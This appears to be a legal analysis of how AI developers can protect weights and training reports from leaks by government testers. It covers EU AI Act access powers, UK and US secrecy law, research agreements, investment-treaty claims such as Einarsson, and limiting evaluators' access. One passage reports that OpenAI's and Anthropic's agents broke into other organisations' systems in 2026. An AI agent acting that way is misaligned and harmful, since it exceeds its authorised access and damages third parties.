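A request must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so a developer that objects to handing over weights should explain why lesser access would be enough. The European Commission text of Article 92 also requires a request to state its purpose and reasons. Developers should keep that statement, because it is the best evidence of how the Commission was supposed to use the access. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting access, which is a good time to propose testing on the developer's own systems.

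Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

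The Commission can also keep a model off the EU market as an interim measure, before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. By contrast, Article 78 sets no penalty for an official who leaks what the developer hands over.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems in summer 2026, may be the first companies to test these rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that both had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security,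 external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings. Stanciuc relayed a Bloomberg report that they might not begin until January, and quoted a spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither account mentions a demand for access to a model. But if the replies aren't enough to determine whether the companies complied, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate their models.

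Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. If the exemption applies to models still in development, a developer may also have grounds to refuse access to an unreleased model, which is often the one it most wants to keep secret.

### Outside experts and the confidential file

When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the model's developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. Experts must keep secrets under Articles 78 and 339. They must also maintain suitable security and delete data they no longer need, as CCIA Europe had asked.

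The regulation sets no fine for an expert who fails to protect secrets, and dismissal would do little to deter someone who was about to join a competitor anyway.

A developer's documents can also reach a competitor's advisers through the case file. In a case against Anthropic, for example, the file might include what OpenAI told the Commission about its own incident. Anthropic could ask to see the file once it received the Commission's preliminary findings. Anthropic would see only redacted copies, but the outside advisers in its confidentiality ring could normally read the whole file.

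None of these advisers may be an employee of the company under investigation. An adviser who joins that company, or another in the same market, within three years of the investigation's end must notify the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. The regulation does not forbid the move, so a technical expert who had read OpenAI's training report could take a job at Anthropic a month later. The expert would still have to keep the report secret, but nobody could easily check whether it influenced their work.

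To reduce this risk, the developer that supplied the report can ask the Commission to let advisers read it only on Commission premises. It can also argue that the harm from disclosing the report, even to advisers, would outweigh the other company's right of defence. The Commission will accept that argument only in exceptional circumstances, but a complete account of an unreleased model's training may well qualify.

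If the Commission wants to disclose material that a developer has claimed is confidential, the developer has one week to object. If the Commission overrules the objection, it must wait at least another week before disclosing the material. The Commission can extend time limits that it sets itself, but the regulation sets the deadline for objecting, so a developer should not count on getting more time.

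This procedure applies only to information obtained for formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model without opening such proceedings. Until it opens them, a developer has to rely on Article 78, Article 339 and the right to be heard that the Court of Justice recognised in *AKZO*. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be in this position for now. The rule on volunteered documents lets others see them through the case file, but it is unclear whether the rule covers what the two companies handed over before any proceedings existed.

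### Proving a leak with the logs off

If the Commission uses its power to have logging disabled, the developer might have no record of which files an evaluator opened or copied.

The regulation requires companies to send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature and requires the Commission to acknowledge receipt, so a developer can prove when the Commission received its training report. The developer would have more trouble proving that an evaluator found the same information while working inside its systems. Developers therefore have a reason to provide sensitive documents separately, in marked copies, instead of leaving them where evaluators can browse.

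The power to disable logging covers only the Commission's access, so the developer can still log what its own employees do, and those logs could decide the case. Suppose 60 employees and six evaluators could have read a file that later reached a competitor, and each was equally likely to have leaked it. The chance that an evaluator leaked it is 6 ÷ 66, or about 9%. If the developer's logs show that 56 of the employees never opened the file, the chance rises to 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. Real suspects are never equally likely to be guilty, but the calculation shows why a developer should restrict and record its own staff's access before an evaluation begins.

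This works only if the developer can separate the two sets of logs. If evaluators use the same accounts and servers as employees, disabling the logs for one group may disable them for both. The developer should offer evaluators a separate copy of the system, which also keeps them away from unrelated work.

A developer could also propose a sealed log that only a court or an agreed outsider could open, like the access records it might negotiate with AISI. The Commission might refuse, but it may disable logging only to the extent necessary and would have to explain why a sealed log was not enough.

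If the Commission keeps no records either, the developer can rely on *Franchet and Byk*, in which EU judges held missing evidence against the institution. The developer's argument would be stronger than the one in that case, because the Commission itself would have ordered the logging turned off.

National investigators have less power to find out what happened inside the Commission. The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities (European Union, 2012) makes EU archives inviolable. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that Slovenia had violated this rule by seizing European Central Bank documents at its national central bank. But the Commission cannot ignore a national judge. In *Zwartveld* (1990), the Court ordered it to give a Dutch judge the documents he wanted for a fraud investigation unless it could show a compelling reason not to.

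### What an EU official risks

An official who leaks a training report is most likely to face discipline. EU staff rules allow penalties up to dismissal, and the Commission can cut a retired official's pension. Former officials must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid one that conflicts with its interests. Whether the leak is also a crime depends on national law, usually Belgian law for staff in Brussels.

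The protocol protects EU staff from legal proceedings over acts in their official capacity, even after they leave. The Commission must waive that protection if doing so would not harm the EU's interests. Selling a report to a competitor would almost certainly not count as an official act, but emailing it to the wrong address during an evaluation may. Outside experts are not EU staff and probably have no such protection, so a developer could sue them in a national court.

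Courts have sometimes enforced secrecy duties against EU institutions. Mondaq's *European Commission ordered to pay compensation for publishing detrimental business information* describes a case brought by Idromacchine, an Italian supplier. The Commission had named the company in a published decision about state aid to someone else and reported that it had failed to perform a contract. The General Court found a breach of professional secrecy and awarded Idromacchine €20,000, but gave its shareholders nothing.

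In *Franchet and Byk*, the Court of First Instance (2008) found that the Commission and its anti-fraud office, OLAF, had acted wrongfully by giving out information about two officials. The Court of Justice of the European Union summary includes press leaks among the ways OLAF had publicly treated the two men as guilty. EU judges are therefore willing to enforce secrecy against the Commission, but both cases were mainly about reputation, and the awards were tiny compared with the value of a training method. According to the European Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), the new regulation took effect only on 10 August 2026, so it has almost no record of its own.

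### Britain has no secrecy statute for AISI

No Act of Parliament appears to create AISI or give it secrecy rules of its own. Its staff are subject to the Civil Service Code, their employment terms and the ordinary law of confidence. DSIT can dismiss someone who breaks these rules, but a leak of business secrets is a crime only in certain circumstances.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers damaging disclosures about subjects such as defence, intelligence, international relations and crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A company's training report does not fall within the Act merely because it is confidential, but a working method for attacking a power grid might, because the Act covers information likely to help someone commit an offence.

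The Act also protects information that another state has supplied in confidence. So a damaging leak of a US developer's report could be a crime if the report reached AISI through CAISI, but might not be if the developer sent it to AISI directly.

Under the National Security Act 2023, someone who discloses a trade secret without authority for or on behalf of a foreign power, or intending to benefit one, can go to prison for up to 14 years. That could cover an AISI employee who gave the report to a foreign government's AI company, but not one who gave it to an ordinary private competitor. Prosecutors could also consider misconduct in public office, a common law offence they have used against officials who sold information to newspapers. It requires serious wrongdoing, so a careless email would not normally be enough.

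### What Ofcom's rule would add

British regulators with legal powers to collect information usually have stricter rules. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a useful comparison because it also deals with large technology companies. Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 forbids disclosing information about a particular business without its consent. Anyone who breaks this rule can go to prison for up to two years.

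But copying section 393 would protect none of AISI's information, because the section covers only information obtained by using a legal power, such as those in the Online Safety Act 2023, and AISI gets its information by consent. Even if Parliament gave AISI compulsory powers, a developer that cooperated voluntarily might get less protection than one that waited for an order. A statute for AISI should cover anything AISI receives or produces through testing.

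The section also has broad exceptions. Ofcom may disclose information to help with its own work, and ministers, the Treasury and the competition authority may receive it for some of their functions. The protection ends if the business stops operating, which matters if a developer fails and someone buys its technology. The section does help against requests for information from the public, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another law forbids officials to disclose.

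There is no well-known prosecution under section 393. A similar offence, with the same maximum sentence, applies to unlawful disclosures of information about identifiable taxpayers held by HMRC, the tax authority. The courts ruled against HMRC over David Hartnett's interview with The Times, but no prosecution appears to have followed. A criminal offence may still discourage leaks, but it's hard to tell how much when prosecutors rarely use it.

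### The debate on statutory testing

The British government has been slow to commit to a law. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, did not say, and replied that existing regulators were best placed to supervise most AI systems. A year later Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation. eWeek noted that a compulsory scheme would have to specify whether it covered only a model or also the agent built on it, including the agent's tools, credentials and permissions. The wider definition would give AISI more of a developer's secrets, including passwords to working systems.

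*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Ministers could have these powers without compulsory testing, but they would probably want test results before using them.

The debate became more urgent in late November, when AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he set out four principles in the exchange with Byrne (control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good) but did not announce a testing law. *We need to draw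 a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

One of these principles could help protect developers' secrets, while another could expose them. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies, which would let them read a training report without taking a copy. But he also wanted developers to tell governments and the public what they know about risks. Byrne, an MP on the committee, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. If Parliament legislates, it may make leaking developers' information a crime but also give developers less control over what AISI publishes.

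### The American Trade Secrets Act

The criminal ban in the US Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) protects foreign companies as well as American ones. A convicted official faces up to a year in prison and must be removed from their job.

The Act covers information that officials learn in their work, including through an examination or investigation, if it relates to a company's trade secrets, processes or operations. That wording should cover CAISI's own test results if they reveal how a model works, but it less clearly covers a score alone.

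The Act applies to people who are federal officers or employees, so it may not cover someone who discloses the report after leaving. It also doesn't cover most contractors, and a British official on loan to CAISI might not count as a federal employee. A developer should therefore ask contractors and visiting staff for personal confidentiality undertakings.

Carelessness is probably not enough for a conviction. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), a federal appeals court upheld a customs official's conviction for disclosing the results of background checks, but it read the Act as requiring that the official knew the information was confidential. So an evaluator who posted a report online by mistake would probably not be guilty. Prosecutions are rare, and none appears to involve AI testing.

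An official who sells a report faces a much heavier penalty under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The Act also covers former officials and contractors. But it does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a government body, so it offers little protection if CAISI shares the report with another agency that has legal authority to receive it.

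### The secrecy rule for joint research

A CRADA, the kind of joint research agreement Spectrum had with the Air Force, would protect a developer better because section 3710a of Title 15 has separate rules for what a company supplies and what the research produces.

The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from the company under a CRADA. This protection has no fixed end date. The laboratory may also protect results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company, and it can exempt those results from the Freedom of Information Act. That would largely solve the problem that Exemption 4 may not cover results CAISI generates itself.

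But the protection for results is optional, so the developer must get it in the agreement. The agreement should specify that transcripts, scores and attack methods qualify, and that CAISI will protect them for the full five years. Five years is probably long enough for an AI model.

A foreign developer may find it harder to get a CRADA. The statute requires laboratories to prefer companies in the United States that will manufacture resulting products there. If a foreign company or government controls the applicant, the laboratory must also consider, where appropriate, whether that country lets Americans enter similar agreements. A London developer can point to AISI's work with American companies, but CAISI does not have to accept the proposal and might say that testing a finished model is not joint research.

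Congress has considered giving government testing a firmer legal basis. The 2024 Future of AI Innovation Act would have established CAISI's predecessor by statute, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a compulsory programme in the Energy Department rather than in CAISI, with the power to request code, training data and weights. That bill will also lapse if the current Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

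### How the regimes compare

| | AI Office | AISI | Ofcom, for comparison | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Officials, outside experts and others who apply the Act; officials remain bound after leaving | Staff, under employment terms and general law | Anyone who discloses protected information | Serving federal employees; the agency itself under a CRADA |
| What is covered | Trade secrets and business information, probably including test results | Information given in confidence; criminal law covers only certain subjects and situations | Business information obtained under legal powers | Business secrets, including those found by examination; joint results if a CRADA provides for it |
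| Permitted sharing | With EU authorities, and with foreign regulators that agree to protect it | No specific statutory limit | For Ofcom's work and listed functions of other bodies | Where the law authorises it |
| Penalty for a leak | Discipline; prosecution depends on national law | Discipline; prison in limited cases | Up to two years in prison | Up to one year and loss of office; longer for theft |
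| Compensation under the secrecy rule | None | None | None | None |
| Record of enforcement | Small awards in cases unrelated to AI | None known | No well-known prosecution | Few prosecutions, none known over AI testing |

### Whether the duties are enough

The best argument for relying on these duties is that they give individual officials a reason to keep secrets. The threat of a criminal record or a lost pension matters even to an evaluator who is about to leave, whether or not the developer sues. The duties also cover officials who never saw the developer's NDA, and in the EU they continue after an official leaves. Companies have given the Commission their internal papers in competition cases for decades under Article 339, and the small number of court awards for wrongful disclosure suggests that this has not seriously harmed them.

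The lack of cases may instead mean that companies rarely discover leaks or can't prove them. A prosecutor has to identify a specific person and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is harder than showing in a civil claim that the tester was probably the source. Officials can also harm a developer without breaking any of these rules, for example by lawfully sharing its report with another government or by using what they remember of it in a trade negotiation.

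Statutory secrecy duties are therefore not enough for a developer's most valuable secrets, at least until the testers publish a record of breaches that outsiders can check. They are a stronger reason to accept API access, where a leak might reveal an unreleased model's abilities a few weeks early. A developer with a choice should keep its weights and training reports on its own systems, especially when the tester is AISI. If the AI Office demands them, the developer should offer to let evaluators read them on those systems.

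## Remedies outside national courts

An investment treaty can let a foreign company take a government to arbitration without having negotiated an arbitration clause, because the government consented in the treaty. But the United States and the United Kingdom have no such treaty with each other, and neither has one with the EU that companies can use. Most AI developers can therefore only seek help from their own government or withhold their next model. Withholding a model is quick and puts real pressure on AISI, but much less on the AI Office.

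### Which developers have a treaty

In a typical investment treaty, two states promise not to expropriate investments by each other's companies without compensation, and to treat those companies fairly. A company that thinks its host state has broken these promises can bring a claim before arbitrators, who can award it money. To bring a claim, the company needs a treaty between its home state and the host state, and a qualifying investment in the host state.

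| Developer's home | Tester | Can the developer bring a treaty claim? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AISI | No treaty |
| United Kingdom | CAISI | No treaty |
| United States | AI Office | No treaty with the EU. American treaties with Poland, Romania and some other member states don't bind the AI Office |
| United Kingdom | AI Office | No. The trade agreement reached after Brexit leaves disputes to the UK and the EU |
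| France | AISI or CAISI | No treaty that lets companies claim |
| United States | Canadian or Australian testers | No. The current trade agreements don't let American companies bring new claims of this kind |
| United States | Singaporean or South Korean testers | Yes, under trade agreements, if the developer has a qualifying investment |

American companies could once bring claims against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), but its replacement ended that right for new disputes. Tribunals have strictly applied time limits to the remaining NAFTA claims. *Split Tribunal Says $2.7B Land Seizure Claim Against Mexico Untimely Under NAFTA* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a Michigan company lost its case because it filed too late and had to pay more than $1 million towards Mexico's legal fees.

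A developer might instead own its British business through a subsidiary in a country that does have a treaty with the UK. That can work if the company sets up the structure early and for real business reasons. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when a dispute over cigarette packaging was already foreseeable, and in 2015 a tribunal refused to hear its claim because it considered the move an abuse. A tribunal would probably also refuse to hear a claim from an American developer that reorganised after discovering a leak.

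### Whether a training report is an investment

Even with a treaty, the developer must show that it invested in the tester's country. *Potential Expropriation Claims Against Data Sharing Requirements* (Peramatukorn, 2022) lists four ways data might count as an investment: as an asset in its own right, through a contract about its use, through intellectual property rights, or as part of a business. Many British treaties also list technical know-how among the assets they protect, which helps a developer whose training method was leaked or misused.

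The harder requirement to meet is a link to the host state. Some tribunals ask whether the investor contributed money or other resources for a certain duration, at some risk, and in a way that helped the host state's economy. A report written in California and lent to AISI for a few weeks of testing does not meet these conditions well. An NDA is also a weak example of an investment, since neither side puts money into anything under it.

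A developer with a subsidiary in London plainly has an investment in the UK, but it would have to explain how the leak harmed that subsidiary. If the American parent owns the training method and the subsidiary mainly sells subscriptions, the UK would argue that any loss occurred in California.

### The seismic data case

The closest precedent is *Einarsson v. Canada*. *Einarsson v Canada and Data as Asset in Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (Lachmann, 2023) calls it the first investor-state case about data. Davey Einarsson and his sons Paul and Russell, all American citizens, owned Geophysical Service Incorporated (GSI), a Canadian company that used sound waves to map the rock beneath the seabed and licensed the results to oil and gas companies. To get permission for a survey, GSI had to give Canadian regulators copies of its data, which the regulators later let others see and copy.

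GSI and Canada disagree about how confidential the data still were. According to the Government of Canada's *Counter-Memorial on Jurisdiction, Merits and Damages* (2023), the law protected such material for five years, regulators extended that to 10 or 15 years in some areas, and GSI knew that the data would then become public. GSI alleged that Canada had released some of GSI's data without its knowledge or consent, and said it had expected the data to remain confidential.

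GSI spent a decade in the Canadian courts. In 2016 an Alberta judge held that GSI owned copyright in the data, but that the legislation had overridden it and ruled out compensation. The judge wrote that the regime had "confiscated" the data and that it was not for the court to rewrite the law. The family's lawyers quoted this passage on the first page of their argument (Lemmens and Seymour (2022), in *Claimants’ Memorial*). In November 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal, and in April 2019 the family began arbitration under NAFTA.

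The family claims that Canada expropriated the business, because oil companies that could copy the data from a regulator had no reason to pay GSI for a licence. It also claims that Canada broke a rule against forcing an investor to hand over proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business.

Canada's answers would mostly be available to a government that had leaked a training report:

- GSI was too late. NAFTA gave investors three years from when they learned of the breach and the loss, and GSI had known about the disclosures for much longer. The family says that the breach was the court rulings, which became final in 2017. Canada calls this an attempt to get around the deadline.
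- GSI went on suing other companies in Canada and the United States, although NAFTA required it to give up overlapping claims for damages.
- GSI accepted the disclosure rules in return for permission to survey, so it never had the right that it says Canada took.
- The released data were only part of the business, which failed because of poor decisions and a weak world economy.

The two sides also disagree widely on value. GSI put the cost of creating its data at about $781 million. Canada replied that Davey Einarsson had bought the older data, which make up almost 60% of the library, for $450,000 in 1993. UNCTAD's *Einarsson v. Canada*, a record kept by the UN trade and development body, lists the claim at $2.529 billion, but the Government of Canada's *Theodore David Einarsson, Harold Paul Einarsson and Russell John Einarsson* now lists it at $534.4 million. The tribunal heard the case in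 Calgary in March 2025. The Canadian government still listed it as active in May 2026, and no award appears to be public.

GSI's one modest success is that the arbitrators agreed to keep references to its seismic data confidential during the case, according to Mealey's *ICSID Tribunal Agrees To Seal Seismic Data In $2.5B Claim Against Canada* (2022). An AI developer could ask for similar protection so that it could bring a claim over a leaked training method without disclosing the method to the public itself.

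### What a developer could take from Einarsson

Peramatukorn argues that in expropriation claims over data, who receives the data matters most. Direct expropriation is unlikely, because a company that hands over a copy of its data still has the data. Indirect expropriation requires the state to deprive the investor of substantially all the benefit of its investment. A government that keeps the data to itself, or shares it with another department, will rarely cause a loss that large unless the department competes with the company. Giving the data to the company's competitors or customers might cause such a loss.

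On that reasoning, a developer would have no expropriation claim if AISI passed its training report to GCHQ or if trade officials read the report before a negotiation. It would have a better claim if AISI gave the report to a British competitor. But a large developer such as Google has many models, customers and other secrets, and its British business would probably survive. The UK could argue, as Canada did, that the leaked material was only part of the business's value. A start-up that depended on one idea would have a stronger claim.

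Accidental leaks, such as an email sent to the wrong address, are also a poor fit for expropriation claims, which usually concern a law, a decision or a deliberate policy. The developer might have a stronger claim under a clause that obliges the host state to give investments "full protection and security", though tribunals disagree about whether such clauses cover more than physical harm.

The odds are not encouraging even for investors covered by a treaty. UNCTAD's *Canada* lists 18 claims against Canada begun between 2012 and 2024. By July 2025, the government had won nine and an investor had won one. The other eight had been settled, had lapsed or were still pending. The successful investor, a wind energy company, had asked for C$568.5 million and received C$25.2 million. The drug maker Eli Lilly sought C$500 million after Canada invalidated two of its patents, and lost. These cases vary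 widely, and other countries' records may be better for investors, but a developer would be unwise to count on a treaty claim to recover its losses.

*Einarsson* also shows that a treaty claim may expire while a developer spends five years in the tester's courts. If a treaty is available, the developer's lawyers should note the deadline on the day they learn of the leak and check whether arbitration would require the developer to drop a damages claim against the competitor.

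### Trade law gives claims to governments

Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, requires members to give companies a legal way to stop others from dishonestly acquiring, using or disclosing their trade secrets. It also requires governments to protect certain test data that companies must submit to them. This is close to what a developer wants, but it covers only data on drugs and agricultural chemicals that use new chemical entities.

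A developer can't enforce either rule itself. WTO agreements are contracts between governments, and only WTO members can bring a case. A US statute bars private parties from challenging government action as a breach of the WTO agreements. In *Portugal v Council* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that it generally can't review EU measures for compliance with WTO rules. British courts don't enforce treaties that Parliament has not put into domestic law. In *Einarsson*, Canada raised the related objection that investors could not invoke NAFTA's chapter on intellectual property.

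A single leak also would not necessarily breach Article 39. The UK could argue that its trade secrets law, and the courts that apply it, provide the required protection and that the developer should use them. A policy of giving foreign companies' documents to national competitors would make a much stronger case for a breach.

Even if the developer's government won a WTO case, the developer might get nothing. WTO panels tell a losing member to change its conduct, but they don't award damages for past harm. A member that refuses to comply may face retaliatory tariffs or similar measures. The losing side can also stall a ruling by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

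Some newer trade agreements deal with software directly. The UK-EU agreement restricts demands for source code, but it lets regulators require code under laws that protect people's safety online, provided there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The UK and the EU could disagree about whether an AI evaluation falls within that exception. A London developer in a dispute with the AI Office could only ask the British government to raise the issue with the EU.

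### What the developer's government can do

An American developer can petition the US Trade Representative under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the government to respond to unfair foreign practices with tariffs and other restrictions. European companies can use a similar complaints procedure under EU law. In both systems officials decide whether to act, and they may well decline to start a trade dispute over one company's training report.

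A government can also take up a company's injury as its own claim under international law, which lawyers call diplomatic protection. The company must normally try the foreign state's courts first. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice said that the right to make the claim generally belongs to the country where the company is incorporated, even if its shareholders live elsewhere, and that this country is free to refuse. If AISI leaked a secret owned by a British company in the Google group, the UK would have to bring the claim against itself, which is very unlikely.

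Breaking an NDA isn't in itself a breach of international law, so the developer's government would need to base its claim on a treaty or some other international duty. It would also need a court, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented in some form.

A private protest is therefore more realistic than a lawsuit between states. The American government could ask DSIT to find out who opened the report, recover copies, remove an evaluator from the work and promise not to share anything further until an investigation is finished. British officials might agree within days, if only because AISI and CAISI want to keep working together. The developer could then get quick action inside the institution that holds the evidence, which it would struggle to get from a court.

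But governments have other interests. The US government may value intelligence from Britain more than one developer's secret, or may not want to draw attention to how CAISI handles foreign companies' documents. The developer will usually have to tell its own government what leaked and why it matters, so more people will know. A small foreign company would also get less attention than OpenAI.

### Controlling access before a leak

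Because these remedies are weak, the practical approach of giving the tester less to leak looks attractive. The most detailed scheme for doing this is the Access–Risk Matrix in RUSI's taskforce report. It sets kinds of access, such as sending queries, reading or changing a model's internals, and seeing training data, against security risks such as theft and accidental exposure. For each combination, Hurel and colleagues give an indicative severity rating and propose controls, which they assign to the developer, the evaluator or both.

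The three levels of access also cover documents. Detailed information about training methods belongs to the middle, grey-box level, and the reasons for design choices belong to the deepest, white-box level, alongside the weights. A developer that withholds its weights but shares a full training report may therefore be giving more access than it realizes.

Three of the principles behind the controls would make a difference to such a report.

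- Under least privilege, an evaluator who tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks might get the model without its safeguards, but probably not an account of how the developer chose its training data.
- Under data minimisation, the developer could send a four-page summary of the facts relevant to the test and keep the 80-page report.
- With time-bound access, evaluators could read the summary on the developer's system for two weeks, after which their accounts would close.

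The practical view is right on this comparison, because these measures work against every kind of loss, including lawful release and misuse, and don't depend on proving who was at fault. A lawsuit helps with only some losses, and only after they have happened.

However, the evidence is weaker than the reasoning. The matrix is based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so its ratings reflect their judgement rather than data on how often testers have leaked. Government testers also bring risks that the study doesn't cover, such as release under a freedom of information law or sharing with an intelligence agency. Nobody has published figures comparing leaks from testers with tight access and those with loose access.

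Tight control of information can also weaken evaluations. Hurel and colleagues cite a September 2025 British government paper that found outside evaluators struggled to get the information they needed, partly because companies worried about commercial secrets. A tester that sees only a summary may miss the training choice that made a model dangerous. Even with tight control, developers still need some legal protection, because evaluators can remember a report they read on the developer's screen.

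### The dispute over AISI's access

On the practical view, testers also have a reason to behave well, which is that they want access to the next model. AISI lost access to new models in September 2026, but not because of any alleged misconduct.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for a US review. Stan relayed this account from Politico, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

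Anthropic appeared to comply with the request. It had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, as AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. Anthropic said the model was available only to a group of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times. The reversal let developers share their models but did not require them to.

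The episode shows that access under a voluntary arrangement can stop almost at once, without a hearing or a breach of contract. Losing even one leading developer's newest model leaves a large gap in the work of an institute that exists to test such models, so the ability to withdraw access gives considerable leverage. In this case, the American government used that leverage. A developer might hesitate to do the same on its own, because it also wants British contracts, data centres and goodwill.

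Neither report mentions a leak by AISI. The stated concern was the security of American systems, which a powerful model could put at risk even if AISI leaked nothing. The reports therefore provide no evidence either way on whether AISI keeps secrets. They also don't show that the threat of losing access makes testers more careful, since Washington did not ask AISI to change how it handled information. Testing that would require comparing the institute's conduct before and after a developer threatened to leave over confidentiality, and no such case is public.

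### What withdrawal can and cannot do

British police used this sanction in May 2017, after The New York Times published photographs of evidence from the Manchester Arena bombing. The police believed the leak came from American officials, so they stopped sharing information about the investigation with them. They resumed within about a day, after receiving new assurances. The pause got both governments' attention far faster than a lawsuit could have, but the photographs stayed public.

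A developer could use the same approach with AISI without ending cooperation altogether. It might restrict AISI to an API, hold back technical documents, or postpone the next test until an outsider has checked the institute's security. A threat to take such limited steps is more believable than a threat to leave for good, because carrying it out would harm the developer less.

How much the threat of losing access deters leaks depends partly on whether the developer can trace them. Suppose, for illustration, that AISI's managers expect a developer to trace 30% of their leaks back to AISI and to cut access after half of those. They would then see a 15% chance of losing access after a leak. If marked copies and access records raised the expected tracing rate to 80%, that chance would rise to 40%. So a developer that relies on this threat still needs the records clauses it would want for a lawsuit.

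A developer's threat to stop working with AISI is also much stronger if other developers would join it, because a developer that leaves alone may simply give its competitors more influence over how the government thinks about AI. However, competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing on whom to deal with.

A developer can less easily withhold access from the AI Office, which can fine it for refusing. The developer can delay a European launch, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models because of regulatory uncertainty. But it loses revenue by delaying, and the Commission keeps the documents it already holds.

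The developer can still limit its cooperation by no longer volunteering documents, answering only formal requests, and contesting demands it considers excessive. The AI Office would then have to work harder for the same information, which gives it some reason to keep developers' trust. But a developer under investigation may not want to look obstructive to the officials who will decide whether to fine it.

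With either tester, withdrawal protects only secrets the developer has not yet shared. Like damages, it cannot make a leaked secret confidential again. Withdrawing in anger can also make the leak harder to trace, because the developer may need the tester's logs and its staff's cooperation to find out where the report went. The developer should first ask the tester to preserve its records and help trace the copies, and then decide whether to share its next model.
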